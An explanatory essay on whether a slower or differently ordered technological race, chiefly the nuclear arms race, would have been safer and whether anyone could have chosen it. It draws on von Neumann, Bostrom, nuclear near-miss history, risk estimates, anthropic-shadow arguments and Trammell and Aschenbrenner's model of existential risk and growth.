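# Would a slower or different technological race have been safer, and could anyone have chosen it?

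## What the question asks

A technological race is a contest in which each side hurries because it expects to lose something if another side gets a technology first. The best-known example is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States exploded its first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in 1949; by the end of 1955 both had tested hydrogen bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann, a member of the American Atomic Energy Commission, warned in *Can we survive technology?* (1955) that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could be decisive in less time than the other side would need to devise a countermeasure. A government that believes this will find it hard to wait, whatever it thinks of the weapons.

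Whether a technological race should have gone differently is really two questions. The first is whether a slower race, a different order of inventions, or fewer and friendlier rivals would have made humanity more likely to survive. The second is whether anyone could have brought these changes about. The answer to one doesn't settle the other, so there are four possible pairs of answers, and they call for quite different actions.

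If a slower or different race would have been safer and someone could have arranged it, the race that took place was a mistake. In that case, the right response to the next one is to find the people who can change it and persuade them, by treaty, law or money, to do so.

Another possibility is that a safer race existed in principle but nobody could have chosen it. In that case, campaigns for restraint achieve little, and they may do harm if the careful party holds back alone and lets a careless one take the lead. Effort is better spent on defences and plans for recovery. Looking for new means of control, such as better ways to verify a treaty, would still make sense, because they could let someone choose the safer race.

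People might also be able to change a race without making anyone safer. A well-meant campaign to slow down could then succeed and leave the world worse off. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) comes close to this view. In its economic model, faster technological progress would probably lower the total risk of catastrophe or leave it unchanged, provided that a planner regulates the technology optimally. That is a large assumption, because it requires a good deal of control over the rules. Someone who accepts the model would leave the speed alone and work on the regulation.

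Finally, perhaps no other race would have been safer and nobody could have arranged one. In that case, even new ways to control the race would not make it safer, and anyone who wants a safer outcome should work on what happens after the technology arrives.

The answers to both questions come in degrees. A small chance of changing a race can justify a lot of effort if the change would matter enough. The questions are also connected, because the means of changing a race can be dangerous. A world government strong enough to slow every laboratory might also be strong enough to halt progress permanently or to rule badly forever. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) lists a "misguided world government" and a repressive global regime, alongside nuclear war, among the ways humanity could lose its future. Whether a slower race would be safer therefore depends partly on who slows it and how.

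### The terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An all-out war between the superpowers might have been one. In Bostrom's view, a smaller nuclear exchange, say between India and Pakistan, would not be one, because it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this bar unnecessarily high, because mass suffering on a planetary scale can fall below it. The usual reason for setting the bar there comes from a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit, retold in *High risk, low reward*, a paper forthcoming in *Philosophy and Public Affairs*. A war that kills ninety-nine per cent of humanity is an immense tragedy, but a war that kills everyone is many times worse, because it also takes away every life that would have come later. Both points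 seem right. A race that humanity survives may still be a horror, so survival should be measured separately from suffering.

Bostrom's definition is a little broader. It includes anything that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth, and he accepts that a lasting failure to develop technology would therefore be an existential disaster. Slowing technological development to a complete stop would not be safe on his definition.

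The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. In 2020 Toby Ord, another philosopher, put the risk of such a catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Spread evenly over those eighty years, that is a hazard rate of about 0.23 per cent a year. The rate in any one year is a poor guide to long-term survival, which depends on cumulative risk, the hazard rate added up over all future time. Ten very dangerous years followed by safety can therefore be better than a thousand moderately dangerous ones.

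State risk is danger that lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition. Two countries that keep large nuclear arsenals on hair-trigger alert, for example, run some risk of accidental war every day until they change the arrangement. Transition risk, which Bostrom later called step risk, comes from introducing a technology and not from the time spent waiting. Before the first atomic explosion, there was some concern that it might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as a real risk given what was known at the time, and all of that risk came from the test itself. Nuclear weapons therefore brought both kinds of danger. The distinction matters for speed because people have a reason to leave a dangerous state quickly, whereas a dangerous step may be safer if they take it slowly.

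Technological races can differ in their speed, the order in which inventions arrive, the number of rivals, the hostility between them and the rules they work under. An attempt to change one of these can easily change another. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) gives an example in which a philanthropist pays for reforms that make scientific institutions more effective. Science speeds up and people become healthier and richer, but a discovery that lets individuals engineer powerful bioweapons also arrives earlier. Artificial intelligence, which might eventually have supplied a defence, does not speed up, because it is developed in companies that the grants don't reach. The philanthropist meant to change the speed of science but also changed the order of inventions, putting the weapon ahead of its defence.

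The number of rivals and the hostility between them can also vary independently. Bostrom discusses an argument about molecular nanotechnology, a still hypothetical technology for building machines atom by atom, in which two roughly equal rivals are enough for disaster. Each has an overriding incentive to build more arms (arms race instability) and, once a crisis comes, to strike first (crisis instability). Weakening these incentives would help in that situation, but reducing the number of rivals would not.

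How strict the rules need to be depends on the technology. Bostrom thinks a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be good enough even if it is sometimes broken, whereas a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines that could survive in the wild might end humanity.

### What it would mean to control a race

Control over a race is the ability of a person, group or set of groups to change whether technologies arrive, when, in what order or under what rules. Anyone who claims that nobody controls technology therefore needs to specify control over what, and by whom.

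The answer can depend on what is being chosen. Bostrom thinks it is probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. Yet he thinks people can affect how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He adds that the extent of this power "depends on how we define 'we'". One scientist can decline to work on a weapon, but a colleague may then take the job. One firm or state can halt its own programme, but this delays the technology only if its rivals are well behind or also stop. If all the rivals could act together, they could stop almost anything. But Bostrom points out that some countries may continue after most have passed a ban, and that bargaining can prevent a treaty even when every party would gain from it. It may therefore be true that humanity could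 have chosen a different race, even if no actual person or government had that choice.

A more sweeping reason to doubt that anyone could have chosen is causal determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. If it is true, the nuclear race was always going to go as it went, but people could still have had control over it, because their decisions were among the causes. When a driver pulls the brake, the train stops because she pulled it, even if earlier causes led her to do so, and it would have kept going if she had not. In the same way, to ask whether anyone had control over a race is to ask whether the technology would have arrived later, or in another form, if a president, a laboratory or a group of states had decided otherwise.

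Some philosophers, called incompatibilists, hold that a choice fixed by earlier causes is not free, and they may deny that the driver deserves any credit. Perhaps they are right about credit, but their argument applies to every decision anyone has ever made, so it cannot show that races are harder to control than trains. If the date of an invention instead depended on chance, such as the decay of a single atom, the future would be open but still nobody would control it. Technological determinism, despite its name, is the separate claim that technology follows its own path, which human choices hardly change. If that were true of races, it would be a reason to doubt that anyone could control them.

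Steering a race also takes more than influencing it. Anyone who makes some difference to a race influences it, but to steer it they must also know roughly which way their actions will push it and be able to keep pushing when others react. Clancy's philanthropist can influence a race but not steer it. Better forecasts might help, but the available ones disagree badly. Clancy draws on a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record in short-term forecasting, estimated the danger from engineered pandemics. The experts' forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In Clancy's model, a gap of that size can determine whether faster science is good at all, so someone with the money to speed up science may not know whether they should.

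### From von Neumann to Bostrom

According to The Free Press, *Fortune* magazine asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, under the title "The Fabulous Future". Most were optimistic, but von Neumann's essay described a crisis. He argued that human reaction times and habits hardly change, so faster technology expands the area an operation covers more than it shortens the time it takes. The industrial revolution could absorb the tensions it created while there was new territory to expand into. By the middle of the twentieth century, the area affected was approaching the size of the earth, and there was no more room. More care would not end the crisis, he argued, because it did not come from accidents or errors.

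Von Neumann thought that people could not ban the dangerous technologies, for several reasons. In a passage that Clancy quotes, he argues that the sciences are too intertwined for anyone to suppress one branch without suppressing them all. Useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that even military secrecy keeps them apart for perhaps five years. Fabius Maximus' *One of humanity’s greatest minds shows us the 21st century* (2018), a blog post that reprints most of the essay with comments, includes his further argument that a ban would need worldwide enforcement, by an authority that could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. He thought the most important reason was that prohibition goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. In his view, even the recent world wars had not disillusioned people enough to change this, so "the counsel of restraint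 is unlikely to be heeded".

*John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, a short web post, quotes von Neumann's line "For progress there is no cure." Instead of a cure, he offered a long series of small, correct decisions. The post also cites a remark by the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that the smartest man in the world was admitting he did not know what to do.

Von Neumann blamed the crisis partly on the speed of progress, so he presumably thought a slower world would have been safer, but he did not believe that anyone could have it. His reasons vary in strength. His argument about a world authority is strong against a ban that must be permanent and fully enforced, but much weaker against a delay. Clancy also notes that von Neumann seems to allow that a dangerous technique can be held back for several years, which could matter a great deal if a transforming technology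 such as advanced AI is close. His cultural argument is a prediction, and his record of predictions was mixed. He expected deliberate intervention in the climate within a few decades and thought that energy might become as free as air, but Fabius Maximus observes that neither had happened some sixty years later. In his closing lines, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, von Neumann himself warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong.

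In *Pale Blue Dot*, the astronomer Carl Sagan (1994) puts the problem on a longer timescale. He imagines a sequence that may have played out on many planets: life appears, then intelligence, then technology that can destroy its makers. Some civilisations set limits on what they may do and "safely pass through the time of perils"; others, "not so lucky or so prudent", perish. In a footnote, he refers to a civilisation that has survived its adolescence. His wording leaves open how much control a civilisation has, since it can choose to be prudent but not to be lucky. Sagan considers a retreat to simple farming under strict controls on knowledge, but judges it unstable because envy, competition and the wish for a better life would sooner or later lead someone to seize a local advantage. He proposes settling other worlds, so that no single disaster could reach everyone.

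The picture has since become the time of perils hypothesis, on which existential risk stays high for some centuries and then, if humanity gets through, falls to a low level. The value of getting through this century safely depends heavily on that later fall. If the risk instead stayed at twenty per cent a century, then in the simplest model in *High risk, low reward* humanity's whole expected future would be worth only four times a single century, and getting safely through this one would gain comparatively little. That paper argues the hypothesis is not well supported. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think there are good reasons to believe it, though they too find that people have defended it surprisingly little.

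Bostrom's paper of 2002 turned these worries into a field of study. It named and defined existential risks, sorted them into types, and argued that trial and error is useless against disasters that leave nobody to learn from them. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the overall chance of such a disaster below 25 per cent, and called this a subjective opinion. The paper also proposed differential technological development, which meant delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protective ones come first. But in 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level, to come early, because it could help with other dangers and because people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. He also did not expect foresight to be enough, noting that people had predicted the nuclear arms race and it still happened.

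## How to judge a history that did not happen

The claim that a slower nuclear race would have been safer is a counterfactual, meaning a claim about what would have happened if something in the past had been different. Nobody can rerun the Cold War to check it, but some counterfactuals still have strong support. If a driver dies after hitting a wall at 100 kilometres an hour, there is good reason to think she would have lived at 40, because only the speed changes, the car and the wall stay the same, and the consequences follow from well-tested physics. For an arms race, it is much harder to change one thing, keep the rest the same, and find well-tested principles for working out the consequences.

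### Why the race is slower

*Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposed six tests for claims about what would have happened if history had gone differently. One is clarity, which means changing a single cause and stating exactly what changes and which result is being judged. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* (Virmajoki, 2020), a commentary on the six tests, uses breakfast to show why this is difficult. Virmajoki ate oatmeal. If there had been no oatmeal because the children had finished it, breakfast would have been bread. If there had been no oatmeal because nobody had gone shopping, there would probably have been no bread either.

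"A slower race" is ambiguous unless we say why it is slower. With less money, governments might have built fewer bombs each year, but they might also have spent less on warning systems and on locks for the weapons. Without the Second World War, the United States would have had less reason to hurry, but later leaders would have lacked the example of Hiroshima, which may have made them more careful. A treaty would have needed rivals who could agree on limits and trust inspections, and such rivals would have been less dangerous to each other at any speed. If physicists had discovered nuclear fission ten years later, the race might have started later and then run just as fast, perhaps in a world that already had long-range missiles.

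Virmajoki doesn't think this ambiguity is serious, because we can simply stipulate that the oatmeal vanishes and everything else stays the same. A historian could likewise imagine the nuclear race at half speed with nothing else altered. That is a sensible way to ask whether speed itself was dangerous, but not whether anyone could have chosen a slower race, because no president could have ordered one without side effects. To answer the second question, the historian has to imagine a change that a real person or government could have made, and count its side effects as part of the choice.

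Anyone judging a history that did not happen also has to specify how others would have reacted. On the Western Front in the First World War, each side countered the other's offensives and the lines hardly moved, so the estimated value of an offensive depends on whether the estimate includes the enemy's response. If the United States had built its hydrogen bomb later, the Soviet Union might have slowed down too, or it might have taken the lead. Two people judging that delay are answering different questions if one holds the Soviet pace fixed and the other lets it change.

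Tetlock and Belkin also want the assumptions behind a counterfactual to be compatible with each other and with the change itself. Their example is the economist Robert Fogel's claim that without railroads, the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. One might support this by saying that Americans would have invented the car engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that implies cars would have arrived fifty years early should also imply that railroads would have been invented. Similarly, someone who argues that a later bomb would have given diplomats more time can't easily also believe that every invention arrives on a schedule nobody can change. Virmajoki finds this test too strict, since we can ask what would have followed from an event even if it was unlikely according to our theories.

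Another test is whether the imagined history changes as little of the real one as possible. A history in which Napoleon has missiles fails it. Virmajoki points out that a far-fetched change can still help to explain what happened, but that small changes show events could easily have gone differently. If a safer race needed only one different decision, somebody could have chosen it, but probably nobody could have if it needed every government to stop fearing its neighbours.

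The other three tests concern the generalisations that link the change to its result. These should fit established theory, fit the statistics and have consequences we can check elsewhere. For example, if haste made nuclear weapons more dangerous by causing accidents, hurried work should cause more accidents in other hazardous industries too. Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought could still produce the counterfactuals it favoured. Virmajoki accepts this and recommends mapping the histories each theory allows. Such a map is useful, but anyone deciding how to act in the next race also needs to know how likely each history is.

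### What eighty years without a nuclear war prove

A safer history is one in which disaster is less likely, even if the outcome is the same. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5 per cent, and the median expert thought that six policies, including a secure network for leaders to talk in a crisis, would together halve the risk. If both estimates are right, the policies would raise the chance of avoiding disaster from 95 per cent to 97.5 per cent. The world would probably avoid it either way, so someone who looked only at the outcome would conclude that the policies had done nothing.

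The fact that the real nuclear race has not ended in catastrophe doesn't show that it was safe. Suppose that the risk of nuclear war is the same every year, and call it *h*. The chance of getting through eighty years without a nuclear war is then (1 − *h*)⁸⁰. This is about 92 per cent if the annual risk is 0.1 per cent, and about 20 per cent if it is 2 per cent. Eighty years without a nuclear war is therefore about 4.6 times as likely at the lower risk. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should now put about 82 per cent on the lower one. That still leaves an 18 per cent chance that the annual risk is 2 per cent, a level most people would find intolerable.

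The record of eighty peaceful years is more useful for ruling out very high risks than for distinguishing between low ones. If the risk of war were 10 per cent a year, the chance of eighty peaceful years would be about 1 in 4,600, and at anything above roughly 3.7 per cent a year it would be less than 1 in 20. But the record can hardly help us distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent, because eighty peaceful years would be very likely at either level.

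The real risk varied, and was presumably much higher in October 1962 than in most other months. The calculation still holds, because it depends on the total risk over the eighty years. A more important qualification is that many nuclear wars would not be existential catastrophes. The hazard rate from nuclear war must therefore be lower than the annual risk of nuclear war, perhaps much lower, and we can't infer how much lower from eighty years without one.

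### The anthropic shadow

Another worry about this record is that only survivors can read it. However common extinctions are, nobody finds one in their own past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this creates a selection effect, which biases the evidence. They call the disasters it hides the anthropic shadow.

Ćirković and colleagues' simplest example is a supervolcano. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a huge eruption in a million years, and humanity would have a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of a hundred planets like Earth, fifty would have no eruption, five would have one and survive, and forty-five would lose all their people. Of the fifty-five planets that still have people, only five, or about 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. Survivors who took 9 per cent as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The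 error grows as the disaster gets deadlier. They conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this argument neglects the evidence that anyone has survived for so long. Suppose that people look back over eleven periods of a million years and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Given that they survived, finding only one eruption favours the higher chance by about 4 to 1, because worlds with many eruptions rarely have survivors. This is the effect behind the anthropic shadow. But surviving all eleven periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11 as it is if the chance is 1 in 2. Together, the survival and the single eruption favour 1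 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

Someone who treated the eruptions like heads in eleven coin tosses, without considering survival, would also get 72 to 1. Thomas shows why the answers match. Once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance that none was fatal depends only on how deadly eruptions are, so it can't distort an estimate of how often they happen.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history. Her existence never depended on Earth's volcanoes, so she can clearly treat humanity's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that a human who knows the same facts has the same evidence and should draw the same conclusion. Survivorship bias does occur in other cases. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet learns little from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack, but would learn a great deal if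 ten young people picked at random had all reached a hundred.

The reply assumes that people should match their beliefs to the known chances in the ordinary way. Thomas thinks they should, but expects this to be controversial, and some philosophers dispute it. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, and on some views merely learning which person you are should then change your beliefs about how likely eruptions were. Thomas's position seems more sensible, since otherwise even a coin toss would need special treatment whenever the result affected how many people would be born.

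The dispute matters less for nuclear war than it first seems. Ćirković and colleagues were writing mainly about natural disasters, and a nuclear war would probably leave many people alive to remember it. A participant in the online discussion *Nuclear war anthropics* accepts that this makes selection a less appealing explanation for the peace. Even on the 2010 formula, if the chance of war was 50 per cent and the chance that observers would survive it was 90 per cent, survivors would underestimate the risk by only about 5 per cent. Eighty years of peace is therefore real but fairly weak evidence about the risk.

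### How close were the near misses?

No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so people who want to estimate the risk often study near misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and wanted to fire, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, cast the only vote against it.

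Much of this story depends on the recollections of Vadim Orlov, another officer on the submarine, which became public about four decades later. Orlov recalled that Savitsky ordered the torpedo readied and that Arkhipov helped to calm him down. It is less clear whether the officers held a formal vote. The commander of another submarine in the group doubted that Savitsky would have fired, so Arkhipov may not have prevented a nuclear attack. Even if the torpedo had destroyed American ships, President Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond.

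Stanislav Petrov's case is different because there was no real attack to misjudge. On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He correctly judged that this was a false alarm and told his superiors so. It is doubtful that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles if he had reported an attack, although that is part of the popular version of the story. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the United Nations later said that a decision to launch could never have rested on a single warning system.

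How much that reassures us depends on the state of alert. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, assume that in calm times both countries would require warnings from both satellites and radar before considering a launch, but that in a crisis either could be enough. In September 1983 relations were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner earlier that month. It is hard to say whether this would have counted as a crisis in the paper's sense. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts disagree about when either country used such procedures, and that military planners may have deliberately kept them unclear.

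People can easily overestimate the chance that a near miss would have led to war. *Nuclear war anthropics* discusses a remark by someone who would have put that chance at about 25 per cent for many near misses, until she noticed what those estimates implied together. With ten independent incidents at 25 per cent each, the chance of escaping all ten would be under 6 per cent. Humanity may have been that lucky, but it is more likely that the estimates were too high. At 2 per cent each, the chance of escaping all ten would be about 82 per cent. A list of near misses shows that warning systems fail and commanders misread events, but not how often the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

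### Estimates of the annual risk

One way to estimate the risk of war from near misses is to break the path to war into steps. Hellman's *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012) does this for a crisis like the one over Cuba. Hellman counted three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 per cent a year. He estimated that such an event had about a one in three chance of leading to a major crisis, and that a major crisis had a 10 to 50 per cent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon. Multiplying these gives a 0.2 to 1 per cent annual chance of nuclear use. Because the fighting might stop there, he put the risk of full-scale nuclear war from this kind of crisis alone at 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year.

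The method makes its assumptions easy to see, but it relies on only three events, and its later steps are largely judgement. The steps may also affect each other. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* points out that deterrence, which may have prevented a war, depends on some risk. If leaders became sure that a crisis could not turn nuclear, they might start more crises.

Barrett and colleagues use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would lead to war by mistake. A false alarm has to occur, pass through the checks and persuade a leader to launch. They give each step a range of values and run the model many times to see how uncertainty about the steps affects the result. They also run it under two assumptions about calm periods, because it is unclear whether leaders would believe a false alarm when relations were good.

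Survey respondents judge the whole path at once. Williams and colleagues collected earlier surveys and converted most of them to annual rates. The table adds approximate annual rates for their own survey.

| Source | Event | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale nuclear war from one kind of crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| 11 nuclear experts, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 0.68% |
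| 79 security experts, 2005 | A nuclear attack within ten years | 2.2% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | At least a tenth of humanity killed by 2100 | 0.11% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |
| Williams and colleagues | At least ten million deaths before 2045 | about 0.25% (experts), about 0.05% (superforecasters) |

The figures differ by a factor of about a hundred, but much of that is because they describe different events. A single terrorist bomb might count as a nuclear attack but would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. The 2005 survey gave a 20 per cent chance of an attack within ten years, and none happened, but a good forecaster's 20 per cent predictions should fail four times out of five. The fairest comparison is between groups who answered the same question. In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert's probability was five times the median superforecaster's,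 and a sample of the American public gave twice the experts' figure. Nobody has been able to test how well experts or superforecasters predict events this rare and this far ahead.

Hellman has also asked people how long nuclear deterrence could last before it failed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* records that almost all of them thought ten years too short and a thousand years too long. That left a hundred years as the natural guess, which implies a risk of about 1 per cent a year. This is weak evidence, since people offered a wide range often settle on the middle. Still, Hellman is right that rough estimates can be useful. If the risk were one in a hundred million a year, nobody would need to worry, but at 1 per cent a year, a child born today would have less than an even chance of living eighty-five years without a nuclear war.

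At the rates estimated in the 2024 survey, a slower race that cut ten years from the time the world lives with large nuclear arsenals would have avoided a 0.5 to 2.5 per cent chance of nuclear weapons killing ten million people. If it had only delayed those years, it would not have reduced the risk unless the world had become safer in the meantime.

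## Whether faster progress shortens the dangerous period

If the world has to pass through a dangerous period, it may be safer to do so quickly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner develop this idea into the strongest argument against slowing down. They accept that new technologies can endanger civilisation and that faster progress can raise the danger for a while, but they conclude that someone who cared only about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

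Aschenbrenner wrote the earlier versions of the paper alone, starting with a 2019 draft. The joint version of December 2024 has two main models. In the simpler one, the hazard rate depends only on technology. In the other, society can also give up some consumption to make itself safer.

### Counting risk by technology instead of by year

In the simpler model, the hazard rate, *h*(*A*), depends only on the level of technology, *A*. Each level includes everything people can do at that stage, whether harmful, such as engineering a virus, or protective, such as making a vaccine. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that technology rises without limit, and that the hazard rate may go up or down as it does but never reaches zero. They leave out natural disasters, citing an estimate that the annual risk of human extinction from them is below one in 870,000.

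If cumulative risk is *X*, the probability that humanity survives is exp(−*X*). The formula is exponential because humanity has to survive every year in turn, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. Cumulative risk can be greater than one because it is not a probability. If it is infinite, the chance of survival is zero. A long future is therefore possible only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero, fast enough for cumulative risk to stay finite.

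The central step is to add up the same risk in a different order. Instead of going year by year, we can go through the levels of technology and count how long the world spends at each. If technology is advancing at speed *s*(*A*) when it reaches level *A*, the world spends 1/*s*(*A*) years on each unit of progress there, so

*X* = ∫ *h*(*A*) / *s*(*A*) d*A*

Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through some levels reduces the risk at those levels. It adds no risk at later levels, because the world would have reached them anyway.

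Suppose the dangerous range of technology takes 200 years to cross, with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year throughout and a negligible one afterwards. Cumulative risk is 0.4, and the chance of survival is 67 per cent. At double speed, the crossing takes 100 years, cumulative risk is 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If progress stops partway across, the danger continues indefinitely. The chance of surviving 1,000 years at the same hazard rate is 14 per cent, and it keeps falling after that.

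People living through an acceleration might still think it a mistake. Suppose the first half of the dangerous period carries a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year and the second half 0.3 per cent. At normal speed, each half lasts 100 years, and the chance of surviving the first century is 90 per cent. At double speed, each half lasts 50 years, and the chance of surviving the first century is 82 per cent. The faster world looks more dangerous over that century, but by the end of it the dangerous period is over. The slower world still has the worse half ahead, and its chance of surviving both halves is 67 per cent.

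If the hazard rate never falls, a temporary acceleration does not change the final outcome. At a constant 0.2 per cent a year, skipping ten years takes 0.02 off an infinite cumulative hazard, so catastrophe is still certain eventually. A permanent acceleration can sometimes change the outcome. Suppose that doubling the level of technology halves the hazard rate. If technology grows linearly, the hazard rate falls too slowly and the cumulative hazard is still infinite, but if technology grows with the square of time, the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity has a chance of never suffering a catastrophe.

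In this model, if technology is leading to a safe future, going faster improves the odds of reaching it. If it isn't, a temporary change of speed doesn't affect whether catastrophe eventually comes. Slowing down doesn't improve the odds in either case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate might be much lower than today's, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the rise of biotechnology again, and if the world were sent back enough times, one of these repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

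The result applies to delays that push back everything that follows. A five-year pause is different if technology then jumps to the level it would have reached anyway. The world would have spent those five years at a lower level of technology, and would have been safer if that level was less dangerous. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's equations, too, a temporary change in the level of technology can raise or lower cumulative risk.

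### Why a richer world might be safer

Nothing in the simpler model explains why the hazard rate would ever fall. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, speeding it up means relying on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. Their second model is meant to explain why it might reverse.

Here, *A* is the most that society could consume. A planner chooses the fraction *x* that people actually consume, and the rest goes on safety, for example by banning risky production or paying for early detection of pandemics. The hazard rate is

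*h* = *k* × *A*ᵅ × *x*ᵝ

where *k* is a constant. Because α is above zero, more technology means more danger if *x* stays the same. Because β is greater than α, society can always make itself safer by keeping consumption fixed and spending all further growth on safety. And because β is greater than 1, each further sacrifice buys less safety than the one before.

The planner cares about people's wellbeing, discounts the future, and values consumption *C* by a standard formula, *u* = (*C*¹⁻ᵞ − 1) / (1 − γ). The number γ measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. When γ is above 1, wellbeing cannot exceed a fixed limit, however much people consume.

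A poor society gains a lot from consumption and has a less valuable future to protect, so the planner at first accepts every new technology and spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises. Later, extra consumption is worth less and the future is worth more, so the planner begins to spend on safety. From then on, the best policy keeps the cost of a little more safety equal to its benefit. With γ at 1.5, the hazard rate the planner accepts eventually halves each time consumption quadruples.

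Economists call a rise and fall of this kind a Kuznets curve. Pollution, for example, can grow as a country industrialises and shrink once its people can afford clean air. Clancy describes the same change as a "pivot to safety", in which a wealthier society gives up some growth for a better chance of survival. Faster progress then helps because the world spends less time at each level of technology, and because a planner who expects a richer future has a reason to be more careful now.

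In this model, humanity can survive only if γ is above 1, in which case the hazard rate falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite. If γ is 1 or less, cumulative risk is infinite even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concentrate on values above 1 partly because these produce the important results, but they also cite supporting estimates from several economists.

Their simulation uses γ = 1.5, growth of 2 per cent a year and a discount rate of 2 per cent. It begins in 1949, and the hazard rate today is about 0.1 per cent a year. The rate rises to a peak of just under 0.2 per cent in about 2049, then declines, in the long run halving about every 170 years. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65 per cent. Because the decline is slow, more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak.

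Two features of this path are hard to like. First, the planner spends nothing on safety until about 2049, so the "optimal" policy clearly does not give humanity the best chance of survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this lack of early spending is unappealing, and say that a small change to the formula would remove it without altering the long run. Second, the later sacrifices are enormous. At their settings, society would be giving up about 70 per cent or more of its possible consumption within a century of the peak. They say that faster growth helps largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe", so their argument does not support leaving technology alone.

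The benefit of acceleration is also fairly small in the simulation. Jumping ten years ahead in every technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A safety measure that cut the hazard rate by a tenth for the next century would help at least as much, and would probably be easier to arrange.

The economist Chad Jones reaches a more cautious view of growth from a similar starting point. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, summarises his paper *The AI Dilemma* as arguing that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. The ceiling on wellbeing explains why. If someone consumes five times the amount at which life would be no better than death, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula implies that she would accept at most a 20 per cent chance of dying in return for unlimited wealth if γ is 2, and only 4 per cent if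 γ is 3. Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the risk of dying.

### Whether the danger is temporary

The case for speed depends on the time of perils hypothesis, which the philosopher David Thorstad doubts in *High risk, low reward*. According to *Summary*, an online digest of that paper, he considers Aschenbrenner's 2020 model the best argument for the hypothesis but rejects its assumption that consumption drives existential risk. Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from growing technology. If so, a society that consumed less might not become much safer, because people would still know how to engineer a virus.

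Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model is robust to this criticism. The model does address part of it, since technology now raises the hazard rate directly. But their reply relies on the assumption that β is greater than α, which guarantees that society can always spend enough on safety to offset the risk that new technology adds. Someone who thinks that dangerous knowledge will create risk faster than any affordable defence can reduce it will reject that assumption. Aschenbrenner allowed for something similar in 2020, writing that it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe if a larger economy brings much more risk and the returns to research diminish quickly. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a review of the earlier paper written with advice from Trammell, found some of the objections to the paper strong and concluded that the paper should not change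 people's views much.

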